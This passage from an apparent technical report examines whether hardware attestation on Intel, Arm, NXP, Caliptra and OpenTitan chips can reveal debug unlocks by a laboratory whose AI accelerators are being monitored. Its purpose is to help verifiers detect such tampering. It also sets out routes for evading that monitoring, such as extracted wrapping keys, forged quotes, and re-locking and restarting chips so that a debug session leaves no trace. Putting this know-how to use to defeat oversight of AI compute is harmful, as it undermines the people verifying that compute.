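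Intel (2024) replied three days later that the findings were "not surprising", because the researchers had physical access to the machines and used vulnerabilities dating back as far as 2017, which it had already mitigated. The machines lacked the latest updates and the write protection that Intel recommends for their flash memory. Those vulnerabilities gave access to the Red state only on Denverton, Apollo Lake, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, and only the last two support SGX. The extracted key was still encrypted, and even if somebody broke the encryption, the key would apply only to the system it came from.

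The encryption was the strongest part of this defence. Corentin Lauverjat of Mithril Security, a company that builds AI services on enclaves, writes in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that Intel encrypts both root keys with a 128-bit global wrapping key before storing them in the fuses. The wrapping key is built into the processor's circuitry and is the same in every chip made from the same mask, the template for printing circuits onto silicon. A flaw in the processor's microcode, its lowest level of internal code, had made the encrypted root keys accessible to Ermolov, but an attacker could not use them without the wrapping key.

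Lauverjat therefore judged the weakness real but not exploitable, with a serious reservation. Nobody can replace a key in a fuse, so once a laboratory has copied the encrypted keys, later updates cannot undo the loss. The security of attestation on those chips now depended on the wrapping key alone. Anyone who also obtained that key could forge Intel attestations. Lauverjat expected reading the wrapping key from the silicon to be orders of magnitude harder than reading the fuses, and considered a software vulnerability the more realistic threat.

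### Developments since 2024

In March 2025, Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* reported the compromise of another key, which protects the management engine's fuses. Those fuses do not hold the SGX root keys. Intel encrypts them so that somebody who reads them out of a working chip still cannot use their contents. Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) repeats that Intel had mitigated all the vulnerabilities involved. Positive Technologies' researchers also claimed a new way to get into an Apollo Lake machine without the chain of older flaws. Intel answered that the machine's manufacturer had never completed the final configuration step that locks it before sale.

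A year later, on 31 March 2026, Ermolov posted that he had extracted the global wrapping key from a Gemini Lake chip. Intel (2026) described this as an extension of the earlier work and confirmed that the wrapping key decrypts each device's unique SGX key. The problem affects only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, and Intel again stated that TDX was not affected.

Intel added the new vulnerability to a March 2022 advisory on its debug hardware. Intel (2022) credits Ermolov, describes the fault as the use of a default cryptographic key in hardware, and rates its severity as medium, at 5.8 out of 10. The company will provide no additional mitigations for these products. The rating reflects the difficulty of the attack, which requires physical access, a privileged user and special internal knowledge. A laboratory that owns the machine already has the access and the privileges, so the rating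 understates the problem for a monitor.

Part of Intel's 2024 reply no longer holds on these two platforms, because the encryption no longer protects a root key that a laboratory extracts. Intel's other point still holds for the root keys themselves, since each chip has its own. But the wrapping key is shared, so a laboratory with many Gemini Lake machines would need to obtain it only once, though it would still have to get each machine's encrypted keys separately. The secrets on which the quotes depend are no longer safe, although Intel's notices do not mention a forged quote and a laboratory would need further work to produce one.

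Lauverjat had expected Intel to respond to a complete compromise by revoking the affected processors, so that verifiers would reject their quotes automatically. Intel instead made what it called "informational changes" to its attestation service, which now refers to the advisory for the first affected processor model. The warning applies to every chip of that model, including those that nobody has opened. Verifiers already work this way, comparing the security level that a platform reports with a reference signed by Intel, and Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* includes Gemini Lake in its tables of affected processors. The cautious policy is to reject the whole model. A monitor watching thousands of these machines would then be unable to rely on attestation from any of them, because a laboratory could have opened any one.

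### When the owner is the suspect

In these notices, Intel recommends installing the latest firmware, write-protecting the flash memory, using hardware that prevents a return to older firmware, and restricting physical access. This is sound advice for an owner who wants a secure machine, but in the monitoring case the owner is the one who wants to get into the chip. A laboratory has no reason to install an update that blocks its access, and it may try to remove one that somebody else installed.

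Hardware protection against old firmware prevents someone with physical access from writing a vulnerable version back into the flash memory. Intel lists this protection as available on Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, but only if the system manufacturer enabled it during manufacture and supported it in the machine's startup firmware. Denverton and several chipsets of the period do not support it. A monitor would need to check whether each model has the protection before the machines reach their owner.

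The final configuration step matters for the same reason. It locks the access rules for the flash memory, disables the manufacturing commands and makes the chip use real fuses instead of values stored in flash. The Apollo Lake machine of 2025 was on sale without this step, so part of it was still in the manufacturing stage of its lifecycle. Customers can check their firmware configuration with CHIPSEC, a free tool from Intel, but it runs on their own computers, so a verifier who accepts results from a laboratory is relying on the laboratory's software.

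A monitor also cannot assume that debug problems are limited to the four platforms. The advisory that now covers the wrapping key originally covered a different flaw, which Ermolov reported with Dmitry Sklyarov and Maxim Goryachy. On some chips, that flaw let an unauthorised person with physical access activate test or debug logic while the chip was running. Intel lists several generations of Core processors and one series of Xeon server processors among the affected products, and plans no further mitigations for that flaw either. The flaw means that some hardware debugging was possible on these chips without a debug token, but Intel does not equate it with a Red Unlock, and it does not imply that anyone can extract SGX keys from them.

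### Whether a quote shows a hardware unlock

Aktas and colleagues give the clearest public answer for TDX. If a hardware unlock enables JTAG or SGX debugging, the change is visible in one of the processor's registers. The TDX module, Intel's signed software for managing trust domains, reads the register and sets a bit called SeamUnderDebug. The processor's microcode uses that bit when it generates a report on a trust domain. Intel's quoting enclave, itself an SGX enclave, then checks the report and signs the quote. Aktas and colleagues conclude that the owner of a trust domain can tell from this whether SGX debugging was enabled.

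As a second safeguard, the processor clears its production keys when SGX debugging is enabled, so the quote will have an invalid signature. This protection is stronger than the flag and makes it largely redundant, because a verifier will reject the quote whatever the flag's value, and a laboratory would have no reason to send it. The flag would be useful if somebody opened JTAG and the production keys remained available, a combination that the reviewers do not discuss. In most cases, the visible sign of an unlocked chip would be a missing report or an invalid signature.

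The review is good evidence of what Intel intended but weaker evidence of what the chips do. The reviewers had the source code of the TDX module and its loaders, but no TDX machine to test it on. They could not inspect the microcode or the hardware design, and they left the unlocking procedure and the generation of quotes out of scope. They knew of no public vulnerability in the debug system of Sapphire Rapids, the first processor family with TDX, but noted that research on Goldmont, an older processor design, had led to access to internal tracing and to modified microcode. On a TDX machine, microcode helps generate the report that is supposed to reveal the unlock. If a laboratory managed to modify that microcode, neither the flag nor the loss of the keys would be dependable.

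Intel's public documents do not explain what an ordinary SGX quote would look like on a chip in the Red state. The manual describes only the DEBUG attribute of an enclave, and the 2020 white paper describes the keys of the management engine. There are two reasons to expect that the quote would fail. TDX quotes depend on an SGX enclave and lose their valid signature when the keys are cleared, so other SGX quotes from the same processor probably lose theirs too. Lauverjat's account of Gemini Lake also implies that the processor was supposed to clear its root keys. However, the same account gives a reason for doubt, because the clearing was incomplete and nothing suggests that a remote verifier could have noticed.

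Intel processors keep a local record of one kind of hardware debugging. Krause (2015), in the proposed Linux kernel change *x86, cpufeature*, noted that software can read a register to find out whether the firmware had enabled silicon debugging and whether anyone had used it. The source code of ReactOS, an open-source operating system, describes one bit of this register as "Debug Occurred". The hardware sets this bit, and software can read it but not change it. It resembles bit 3 of the SPDM record, which covers the period since the last reset. But Intel has not documented it as part of a quote, and an enclave cannot read such registers itself. A verifier would have to get the value from the operating system, which the laboratory controls.

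### After the chip restarts

Red Unlock most nearly meets the first of the three conditions for a visible trace, which is that the root of trust detects the route. The researchers used vulnerabilities to reach a state that Intel had designed, so the chip's debug logic probably detected the change even though nobody had authorised it.

The record is less likely to last until the next report. According to Intel, the fuse controller blocks the management engine's production keys during debugging but does not destroy them, and the debug token is stored in ordinary flash memory. A chip that restarts without the token should therefore return to the Green state with its keys intact. If the SGX keys behave the same way, the next quote will be valid. Intel has not published any equivalent of OpenTitan's one-way repair state for SGX or TDX, or any permanent debug record that a quote would include.

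The table sets out what a verifier of a TDX machine should expect to receive, if the processor behaves as Aktas and colleagues describe and keeps no permanent record:

| What has happened | Debug attribute in the quote | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is locked and the owner runs a production trust domain | 0 | valid |
| The chip is locked and the owner runs a debug trust domain | 1 | valid |
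| The chip is unlocked, with SGX debugging enabled, when it reports | 0 or 1 | invalid |
| Somebody unlocked the chip last week, then locked and restarted it | 0 | valid |
| A laboratory has copied the signing keys | whatever the laboratory chooses | valid |

A chip that was unlocked last week and has since been locked again looks the same as one that has never been unlocked. Frequent reports would make an unlock harder to hide, because the chip would miss any report due while it was unlocked.

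The last row is still hypothetical for a hardware unlock on a TDX machine, but it is close to reality on Gemini Lake. A laboratory with the decrypted root keys could derive the keys that depend on them without unlocking that chip again.

Intel will soon have to redesign part of this arrangement. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reported in October that Xeon 7 will be the last Intel processor with SGX, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* names TDX as the replacement. In the version that Google reviewed, TDX relies on an SGX enclave to sign its quotes, so later processors will need another signer. When Intel makes this change, it could also document what happens to the new signing key during a hardware unlock and add a fuse that permanently records the unlock.

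## Arm: lifecycle states in attestation tokens

Attestation tokens from Arm-based chips report the hardware's state more directly than Intel's quotes do. Arm designs processors that other companies build into their own chips, and its Platform Security Architecture (PSA) describes how such a chip should start, protect its keys and attest. A PSA token must include the chip's lifecycle state, and some states mean that debugging is open. But the token gives only the current state, so a chip that has left debugging by an approved route reports the same value as one that nobody has opened.

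### What switches debugging on

Many Arm processors divide their software into two worlds. The non-secure world runs the operating system and applications, while the secure world runs code that handles keys and other secrets. Arm's name for the hardware that separates them is TrustZone. In the long-standing arrangement, four signals into the processor control what a debugger can do in each world:

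| | Invasive debugging | Non-invasive debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Non-secure world | DBGEN | NIDEN |
| Secure world | SPIDEN | SPNIDEN |

Permission for invasive debugging includes permission to observe. Debugging the secure world requires both signals in a column, so a chipmaker can turn on DBGEN alone to let developers halt ordinary programs without giving them access to the secure world.

The chipmaker decides what drives these signals, and the simplest choice is a set of fuses. Arm's *Platform Security Guide for A-Profile* (2021) recommends that blowing a security fuse should always add protection and never remove it. A new chip then starts with debugging open, and blown fuses close it. If the chip misread a blown fuse as blank, however, a port would be left open. The guide therefore says fuse values should be stable before any circuit that depends on them starts, and it warns that programming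 a fuse twice can degrade it until it appears blank.

The alternative is authenticated debug access, in which the debugger proves its identity with a secret or a certificate. In the certificate method, the debugger presents a certificate signed by the vendor, then signs a fresh challenge from the chip to prove that it holds the matching private key. The certificate and the signed challenge together serve as a debug token. The root of trust checks both and turns on only the signals that the certificate allows.

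Software on the chip can read the current state of the signals from a status register. A PSA token does not include them, so the verifier has to infer from the lifecycle state what a debugger could access.

### The seven values of the lifecycle claim

*Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* (Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, 2025) defines the token as a profile of EAT. The document, RFC 9783, describes Arm's format and is not an internet standard. Instead of dbgstat, the token has a mandatory security lifecycle claim, a 16-bit number. The upper byte gives the main state, and manufacturers can use the lower byte for their own sub-states.

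The meanings below come mostly from PSA Certified, whose security model defines the states. The last column shows whether the model lets the chip sign a token with its production attestation key.

| Range | State | Meaning | Can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x0000–0x00FF | Unknown | Invalid; must never occur | no |
| 0x1000–0x10FF | Assembly and test | In the factory, with debug ports possibly open and no production secrets | no |
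| 0x2000–0x20FF | Root of trust provisioning | The factory installs and locks the production secrets | no |
| 0x3000–0x30FF | Secured | Normal operation | yes |
| 0x4000–0x40FF | Debugging outside the root of trust | A debugger can reach other parts of the chip, but the root of trust is intact | yes, if recoverable |
| 0x5000–0x50FF | Recoverable debugging of the root of trust | A debugger may control the root of trust but cannot reach its secrets | no |
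| 0x6000–0x60FF | Decommissioned | The production secrets are permanently inaccessible | no |

The lifecycle claim in RFC 9783's example token has the value 12288, or 0x3000 in hexadecimal, which means the chip is secured. A verifier should compare only the upper byte unless its developer knows what the manufacturer uses the lower byte for.

RFC 9783 contradicts itself about 0x4000. The formal definition and the state diagram describe debugging outside the root of trust (RoT), but a table that matches values to states labels 0x4000 "Non-Recoverable PSA RoT Debug". That label would mean nearly the opposite, that the debugger had reached the root of trust and the chip could not recover. It is almost certainly a mistake, since according to the text, verifiers can trust reports from a chip in this state. A developer who worked from the table alone could still build a chip that reports the wrong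 value.

### Why debugging the root of trust is a separate state

An early draft of the security model, Arm (2019), explains the reasoning in more detail than the current version. It sorts access into four levels. The lowest, basic diagnostics, reveals no secrets and leaves the chip fully secured. The next three are debugging of the non-secure world, an application's own secure services, and the root of trust.

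The last boundary is important because a debugger that controls the root of trust could falsify a report before the chip signs it, as with the SPDM record. While the root of trust is intact, it can sign a truthful report that somebody is debugging another part of the chip. Arm therefore requires an explicit debug state in the token for the lower levels and withholds the production keys at the highest level. The verifier can then infer root-of-trust debugging only from the absence of a token with a valid production signature.

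The format therefore includes two values, 0x5000 and 0x6000, that a chip following the model can never send under its production key. If a verifier received 0x5000 with a valid production signature, the chip would have broken the rule that is supposed to protect the key.

The position of the boundary depends on the hardware. Arm gives the example of a TrustZone chip that can isolate the secure world from a debugger in the non-secure world but cannot separate the root of trust from other secure services. Turning on DBGEN alone would put this chip in the 0x4000 range. Also turning on SPIDEN would expose the root of trust, even if the engineer wanted to examine only an application's secure service.

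A chip can recover from debugging of its root of trust only if it has dedicated hardware that detects entry into the debug state, hides the chip's secrets during debugging, and verifies that the chip is trustworthy again before restoring them. Without this hardware, debugging the root of trust decommissions the chip.

### Which states a verifier can accept

Tschofenig and colleagues allow a verifier to trust reports only from chips in the secured state or in the state for debugging outside the root of trust. The verifier can trust a report and still reject the chip. A valid token with 0x4000, the value for the debugging state, is good evidence that a debugger has access to something on the chip, and the verifier has to decide whether that access matters.

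In a monitor of AI accelerators, the firmware that counts an accelerator's work would probably be outside the root of trust, which designers try to keep small. If debugging were enabled outside the root of trust, a laboratory could change the count in memory while the root of trust correctly reported that it was intact. RFC 9783 notes that any debug state exposes memory that the chip would otherwise protect. The sensible policy is to accept only lifecycle values from 0x3000 to 0x30FF.

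Another reason to reject 0x4000 is that the lifecycle claim has one range for two kinds of debugging outside the root of trust. PSA Certified separates these into a recoverable kind, from which the chip can still attest, and a non-recoverable kind, from which it cannot. A manufacturer could distinguish them in the lower byte, but the verifier would need the manufacturer's documentation to interpret it.

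Even a secured chip may run firmware with debugging features. In the security model for its server architecture, Arm (2021) warns that a firmware release may include revealing logs or debugging capabilities, and asks verifiers to use information about each release as well as the chip's lifecycle status. A laboratory might be able to run a vendor-signed debug build on a secured chip. The verifier could detect the build from the measurements in the token, provided that its reference values did not include that build.

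### After a recoverable session

Suppose a laboratory has a valid debug certificate for a chip that supports recoverable debugging of the root of trust. After the laboratory finishes and the chip resets and restores its secrets, the next token shows 0x3000 and has a valid signature from the same attestation key as before.

The standard PSA token does not record the session. Its lifecycle claim covers only the current state, and no other claim covers earlier ones. The chip's fuses might not record it either, because a blown fuse cannot be reset, so the chip has to keep a temporary state somewhere else.

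Under PSA Certified, the chip derives its storage keys from a device secret and the lifecycle state, which stops a debugger from decrypting data saved in the secured state. After a recoverable debug session, the chip must derive the original keys again or it would lose access to that data, so the keys preserve no trace of the session.

Under the model, a chip has to reset to enter or leave the secured state, so a verifier that sees "secured" should be able to infer that the chip has been in that state since its last reset. As long as the chip does reset at these transitions, "secured" is closer to EAT's disabled-since-boot than to plain "disabled".

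A verifier can extend this with the boot seed, a value that the chip creates at each start, much as it could with EAT's boot count. If two "secured" tokens have the same seed, debugging should have been closed throughout the interval between them. If the seeds differ, a recoverable debug session could have taken place in that interval. Unlike the boot count, the seeds do not show how many times the chip restarted. The seed is optional in RFC 9783, although an earlier version of the format required it.

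A manufacturer could add a permanent record of debugging without changing the token format. The chip could blow a fuse before opening the debug port and afterwards report, say, 0x3001 for "secured, but previously debugged". The rules for sub-states seem to permit this, because the chip would still have every property of the secured state. Neither RFC 9783 nor the security model requires such a record, so a monitor would have to negotiate it with the manufacturer before buying the chips.

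### The platform token on server processors

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is for larger processors, including those in servers. It protects virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, from the host's software, much as Intel's TDX does. *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token* (Frost, Fossati and Mandyam, 2026), which is a draft and not a standard, describes CCA's attestation format. The chip produces a platform token about its own hardware and firmware, and a realm token about the virtual machine.

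The platform token must include a lifecycle claim with the same ranges as the PSA token. CCA adds a realm world and a root world, which enforces the boundaries between all the others, and the lifecycle state depends on which of them somebody is debugging:

- Debugging the realm manager, the firmware that controls the realms, is always recoverable and gives 0x4000.
- Debugging the root world gives 0x5000 if the chip has a separate hardware root of trust.
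- Without that separate hardware, debugging the root world is usually non-recoverable and gives 0x6000.

Frost and colleagues tell verifiers to check that the platform is secured. They add that the two recoverable debug states may mean the platform is only temporarily unsuitable, so a verifier can record a warning instead of a complete failure. This suggests that a verifier might receive a readable 0x5000, but the PSA rule against signing in that state would prevent it.

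A cloud customer can reasonably wait and try again later, but a monitor should keep the rejected token permanently because it may be the only evidence of the debug session. After a restart, the platform can return to 0x3000, and the draft has no claim for past debugging. Its optional claim for production phases and tests covers only the factory.

The lifecycle state in a platform token can also be out of date. In the reference design, the realm manager obtains a signing key when it starts, and the platform token includes a hash of the public half of that key. The verifier's nonce goes into the realm token, which the realm manager signs, so the platform token can date from startup. A laboratory that copied the realm manager's private key could sign new realm tokens and attach an old platform token that showed "secured". Debugging the realm manager might expose this key, so a chip needs to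 use different keys in its debug and secured states.

### The NXP LPC55S69

All of this assumes that a chip locks its debug port when the specification requires it to. In 2023 the server maker Oxide found that NXP's LPC55S69 could fail to do so. Oxide uses this small Arm-based processor as the root of trust in its machines. *A Gap in the TrustZone Preset Settings for the LPC55S69* (Abbott, 2023) describes the problem.

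The manufacturer of a product based on this chip can set debugging to be always available, always disabled or available only after authentication. NXP presented this choice as independent of the firmware that the chip would later run. The chip also accepts optional security settings attached to a firmware image, and Oxide discovered that certain values could hand control to the firmware before the chip had finished locking itself. This had two possible consequences:

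- Someone who could sign firmware for the chip could open debugging even though the factory settings disabled it.
- Someone with access during manufacture could use unsigned firmware to extract the device secret.

NXP considered this a gap in design and documentation, and Oxide considered it a vulnerability. The argument for NXP's view is that anyone with the signing key can already run whatever firmware they like, so an open debug port adds little. Abbott replies that a port could make it significantly easier to extract a chip's secrets. For monitoring, it also matters who has the key. An accelerator's vendor would normally keep it, so a laboratory would need the vendor's help, a stolen key or a suitable image that the vendor had already signed. NXP's argument is therefore reassuring if the monitor trusts the vendor, but less so if the vendor and the laboratory answer to the same government.

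Oxide's account does not discuss PSA tokens, but the lifecycle rules suggest what one would have shown. If a chip derived its lifecycle claim from the factory settings and signed firmware then opened the debug port, those settings would not change, and the token would still show 0x3000 with a valid signature. The claim would be false, because debugging had opened without the reset and change of state that PSA requires. The verifier's best chance of detecting this would be the firmware measurement, which should differ from its reference value if it covered the attached settings. Reporting the live debug signals might also help, unless the debugger had altered the code that read them.

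Extracting the secret behind a chip's attestation keys during manufacture would be harder to detect, because the chip would be in a factory state and no monitor would be asking for reports. The attacker could then complete the normal manufacturing steps and ship the chip, which would correctly report 0x3000 for the rest of its life. With the copied secret, the attacker could forge tokens with any lifecycle value.

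PSA's rules are meant to prevent this by keeping production secrets out of the chip during assembly and test. They also call for signed firmware and closed or controlled debug ports during provisioning. On the LPC55S69, the device secret could exist while the chip still accepted unsigned firmware. Abbott suggests that good manufacturing tools may reduce the risk. A trusted party could generate a new device secret at the end of production, which would make any earlier copy useless. A laboratory that receives only finished chips could not copy the secret during production, but a government with access to the factory might be able to.

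NXP agreed in October 2023 to publish the problem as a non-security erratum, and Oxide stopped using the optional settings. Neither company requested a CVE number, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability. A verifier that relied on CVE listings to decide which chips to distrust would have missed this one.

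## Caliptra and OpenTitan: keys that change when debugging is opened

On a chip that follows the Caliptra or OpenTitan design, opening the debug port changes the chip's keys. The chip may still be able to sign a report, but not with a key that its manufacturer certified, so a verifier will reject the report even if the laboratory has altered the flags in memory. A production OpenTitan chip can be reopened only by moving it to the repair state, which changes the keys permanently. Caliptra also allows an authorised debug unlock that changes them only until the next power cycle.

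### Caliptra in data-centre chips

Caliptra is a root of trust that chipmakers build into a larger chip. It has a small processor, permanent start-up code (ROM) and cryptographic hardware, and takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that maintains it, intends it for data-centre processors, GPUs, network cards and drives. Its circuit descriptions and firmware are open source.

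CHIPS Alliance lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed to using Caliptra. Google and Microsoft both design AI accelerators, but the list does not include model names, and a commitment does not show that a chip has shipped. NVIDIA contributed to the specification, which is weaker evidence of adoption. None of this confirms that any particular accelerator contains Caliptra in 2026, so a monitor would need confirmation from the manufacturer for each model.

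Version 1.0 of the specification, from March 2024, has only what its designers now call passive mode, in which the rest of the chip manages start-up and signals its state to Caliptra. Version 2.0, from July 2025, adds a larger subsystem with its own fuse controller, a second processor for the manufacturer's firmware, and a lifecycle controller taken from OpenTitan.

### What happens to Caliptra's keys

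Caliptra's security state is a three-bit value. The top bit is the debug-locked signal, which is 1 when debugging is closed and 0 when it is open. The other two bits give the stage of the chip's life. CHIPS Alliance defines four main states:

| Value | State | Device secret in use | Caliptra's debug port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Unprovisioned, debugging open | debug value | open |
| 101 | Manufacturing, debugging locked | production value | closed |
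| 111 | Production, debugging locked | production value | closed |
| 011 | Production, debugging open | debug value | open |

The production secret is stored encrypted in fuses. When the chip starts from power-off (a cold boot), hardware decrypts the secret, derives the first identity key from it and erases the decrypted copy. Later keys stay in a key vault, where firmware can use but not read them.

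When a production chip goes from 111 to 011, Caliptra clears the vault, replaces the device secret with a "well-known" debug value, and switches to a debug version of the key that decrypts the secret before opening the debug port. If all chips of a design use the same debug values, they will derive the same identity, and a verifier could not tell which chip had sent a report. Shared replacement keys were the flaw in Intel's debug system, but they do no harm here as long as nobody uses them to protect anything.

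The certificates also show the change. The manufacturer certifies the chip's first key, IDevID, in the factory. IDevID certifies a second key, LDevID, which also depends on field entropy, a secret that the owner can program into fuses. LDevID certifies a key for the first firmware, and the chain continues to the key that signs the verifier's nonce. The firmware key's certificate has the DICE debug flag set if debugging is not locked. It also contains a hash that covers the lifecycle state and the debug-locked signal. Caliptra also uses the security state as an input when it derives the firmware key.

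When debugging is opened, Caliptra mixes in the state and also replaces the production secret. The certificate chain then no longer leads back to the manufacturer, so the debug flag appears only in a certificate that the verifier should reject anyway. If Caliptra mixed in the state but kept the secret, LDevID would stay the same and would sign a valid certificate with the flag set, giving the verifier readable, authenticated evidence of debugging. The flag is therefore mainly useful as a backup, in case a fault leaves the production secret in place.

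### The authorised unlock in version 2

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) keeps most of OpenTitan's lifecycle states and, like OpenTitan, lets a chip move only forward through its life. It replaces the development state with one for manufacturing, MANUF, in which the factory installs the device secret. The rules for debugging are looser than OpenTitan's:

| | OpenTitan | Caliptra subsystem 2.1 |
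|---|---|---|
| Temporary debug unlock in production (PROD) | not possible | possible with a signed token |
| Temporary debug unlock in production without repair (PROD_END) | not possible | possible with a signed token |
| Moving from production to repair (RMA) | token unique to the chip | token and a signal on a physical pin |
| Moving to scrap | no token | signal on a physical pin |

The second row could mislead a verifier because PROD_END on an OpenTitan chip means that nobody can reopen debugging through the lifecycle system, whereas on a Caliptra chip it rules out only the repair state.

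A production unlock goes through these steps:

1. Somebody sets a "debug intent" pin before the subsystem starts, then requests an unlock.
2. Hardware erases the working copies of the device secret and the field entropy.
3. The requester asks for one of eight levels of access. The chip answers with its unique identifier and a random 48-byte challenge.
4. Whoever holds the private keys for that level signs the challenge twice, with a conventional algorithm and with one that should resist quantum computers.
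5. The chip checks the public keys against a hash in its fuses, verifies both signatures and grants the level.

Whichever level is requested, the chip erases its secrets in step 2, before it checks whether the requester has permission. Even a failed request should therefore stop the chip from signing with its production keys until the next cold boot. The lowest level opens Caliptra's own processor and the manufacturer's control processor. The chipmaker decides what the other levels open, such as an accelerator's compute units.

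CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands* makes the unlock commands optional for manufacturers. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra SPDM VDM Commands* describes how to send them over SPDM. A server's management controller could therefore deliver the token, but software alone could not open the port because somebody has to set the pin. A laboratory that owns the board controls the pin, so it needs only the signature. It cannot save a token for later because each challenge is new.

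### How OpenTitan ties its keys to the lifecycle state

An OpenTitan chip in the repair state derives different keys because the lifecycle state is an input to the first key it computes. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives the formula:

CreatorRootKey = KM_DERIVE(RootKey, HardwareRevisionSecret | RomHash | HealthStateMeasurement | DeviceIdentifier | SoftwareBindingValue)

RootKey is the device secret, and KM_DERIVE is a one-way function that combines it with the other inputs. HardwareRevisionSecret is built into the circuits, and RomHash is a hash of the start-up code. HealthStateMeasurement holds the lifecycle state, and also the debug mode if one lifecycle state allows several debug settings. For attestation, SoftwareBindingValue is a hash of the chip's one-time-programmed configuration. The vertical bars show that the inputs are joined into one string. OpenTitan requires that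 no two sets of inputs produce the same string, which a designer can ensure by giving each input a fixed width.

The chip derives its manufacturer-certified identity from CreatorRootKey. After the chip moves to the repair state, RootKey is still present and the key manager still works, but HealthStateMeasurement, an input to CreatorRootKey, has changed. The chip therefore computes a different CreatorRootKey and a different identity. It cannot return to the production state, so it can never derive the original key again.

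The manufacturer controls the repair tokens, so it could otherwise put a customer's chip into repair and use it to impersonate the customer. OpenTitan mixes the lifecycle state into its key derivation so that even the manufacturer cannot recreate the customer's keys this way. For a monitor, this means that a valid repair token from the manufacturer would not by itself give a laboratory a chip that could both be debugged and sign as a production part.

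OpenTitan's documents disagree about whether every lifecycle state has its own keys. The lifecycle overview gives each state a separate set, but the key manager's *Theory of Operation* states that the chip does not use the raw lifecycle value and that some states lead to the same keys. The protection described above requires production and repair to have different values. A monitor should confirm this in the finished chip, because the overview's claim about every state is not reliable.

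### A worked example

The mechanism is easier to follow with only three inputs. Let S be the device secret, L the lifecycle value and F the hash of the firmware. The chip computes:

K = HMAC(S, L ‖ F)

(sk, pk) = KeyGen(K)

The symbol ‖ joins two values, and KeyGen turns K into a private key sk and a public key pk. In the factory, the manufacturer computes pk with L = PROD and signs a certificate for it. Later, a verifier sends a nonce n, and the chip returns the certificate with a signed report:

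R = (L, F, n)

σ = Sign(sk, R)

The verifier makes three checks. The certificate check tests whether the manufacturer signed pk. The signature check tests whether σ is a valid signature on R under pk. The content check tests whether L is PROD, F matches its reference value and n is the right nonce.

Now suppose that somebody moves the chip to repair. The secret and firmware stay the same, but the chip computes:

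K′ = HMAC(S, RMA ‖ F)

K′ differs from K, so the new private key sk′ does not match pk. If the chip signs a report with sk′ and sends its old certificate, the certificate check passes and the signature check fails. Altered firmware could write PROD in the report to pass the content check, but the signature check would still fail. If the chip instead sends a certificate for its new public key, the certificate check fails because the manufacturer never signed that key.

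| Situation | Certificate check | Signature check | Content check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production chip | pass | pass | pass |
| Chip in repair sends its old certificate | pass | fail | pass if the firmware writes PROD |
| Chip in repair makes a new certificate | fail | pass | pass if the firmware writes PROD |
| Laboratory knows S and F and computes K itself | pass | pass | pass |

A failed signature shows only that the verifier is not communicating with the production chip it expected. The same check would fail if F had changed instead of L, if the chip were counterfeit, or if it had a hardware fault, so the verifier would have to inspect the chip to find the cause. An authenticated debug flag would be more informative.

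In Caliptra, debugging replaces S as well as changing the state value, so even a key derived from S alone would be wrong.

### What a restart undoes

The CHIPS Alliance subsystem specification for Caliptra describes in two incompatible ways what happens to the chip's secrets when debugging is opened. One passage describes the hardware erasing them so that they are "irreversibly destroyed". Another describes the secret parts of the fuse memory as "temporarily zeroized" in debug mode. The main Caliptra specification supports the second description. The fuses of a production chip with debugging open still hold the production secret, and a cold boot can return the chip to the locked state. The hardware most likely destroys only the working copy.

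After the cold boot, the chip should decrypt the same secret, derive the same keys and match the same certificates as before. The specifications do not require a permanent debug record, so a laboratory with a valid token could debug an accelerator, power-cycle it and return it to service without the session showing in its next report.

Caliptra keeps a history within each power cycle. It maintains a running hash of every firmware version and configuration since the last cold boot, including the lifecycle state and the debug-locked signal. The verifier can reconstruct the sequence by replaying a log and checking the result against the hash. Caliptra also counts restarts of the chip's other components. The hash and the count both reset at a cold boot, so neither can show what happened in an earlier power cycle. The firmware's diagnostic log would be a poor substitute, because anyone who can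 send commands to the root of trust can clear it without authorisation.

A manufacturer could make the change permanent by having the chip destroy its device secret before every debug unlock. CHIPS Alliance already requires a way to do this, by programming all the secret's fuse bits to 1, in Caliptra chips seeking FIPS 140-3, a US government certification for cryptographic hardware. The chip could then never sign as a production part again, but an honest owner would also lose the chip's identity after any debugging, as happens with OpenTitan's repair state.

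OpenTitan also keeps a permanent trace of failed attempts to change a chip's lifecycle state. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the lifecycle controller limits a chip to 24 attempted state changes over its life, successful or not. The controller adds one to a counter in one-time-programmable memory before it checks a token, so even a wrong guess counts. If a chip left the factory with a count of five and later showed six, somebody had tried to change its state. OpenTitan does not include this counter in HealthStateMeasurement, so the manufacturer would have to add it to the attestation report. Caliptra's subsystem reuses the controller, but its production unlock is separate from the lifecycle states and would probably leave the count unchanged.

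### Debug ports elsewhere on the accelerator

Caliptra occupies a tiny part of an accelerator, and a laboratory that wanted to falsify a count of the chip's work might need only a debug port elsewhere on the chip.

CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to be in an insecure state, with its secrets cleared, whenever the surrounding chip enters a debug state. But in passive mode Caliptra relies on the surrounding chip to signal that state. If the chipmaker failed to connect a debug port to the signal, somebody could open that port while Caliptra remained locked and kept signing with its production keys. The signature would be genuine, and the debug-locked value would be correct for Caliptra but wrong for the accelerator as a whole.

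Another weak point is that, in passive mode, Caliptra samples the debug state only as it comes out of reset, so a later change from locked to unlocked has no effect until the next reset. A chipmaker therefore has to reset Caliptra before opening any other port, or production signing could continue during the debug session. Scan mode is an exception, because Caliptra erases its keys at once if the chip enters that mode at any time after power-up.

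The version 2 subsystem gives chipmakers more of the necessary hardware, supplying the lifecycle state to the rest of the chip, along with separate signals for scan testing and for the chip-wide debug port. To use the Caliptra name for the subsystem, a chipmaker must leave several components unchanged, including the lifecycle and fuse controllers. But it can still choose which features each debug level opens, and everything outside the subsystem is its own design. A monitor can read Caliptra's source code, but would need the chipmaker's private documents to find every other port and the signal that controls it.

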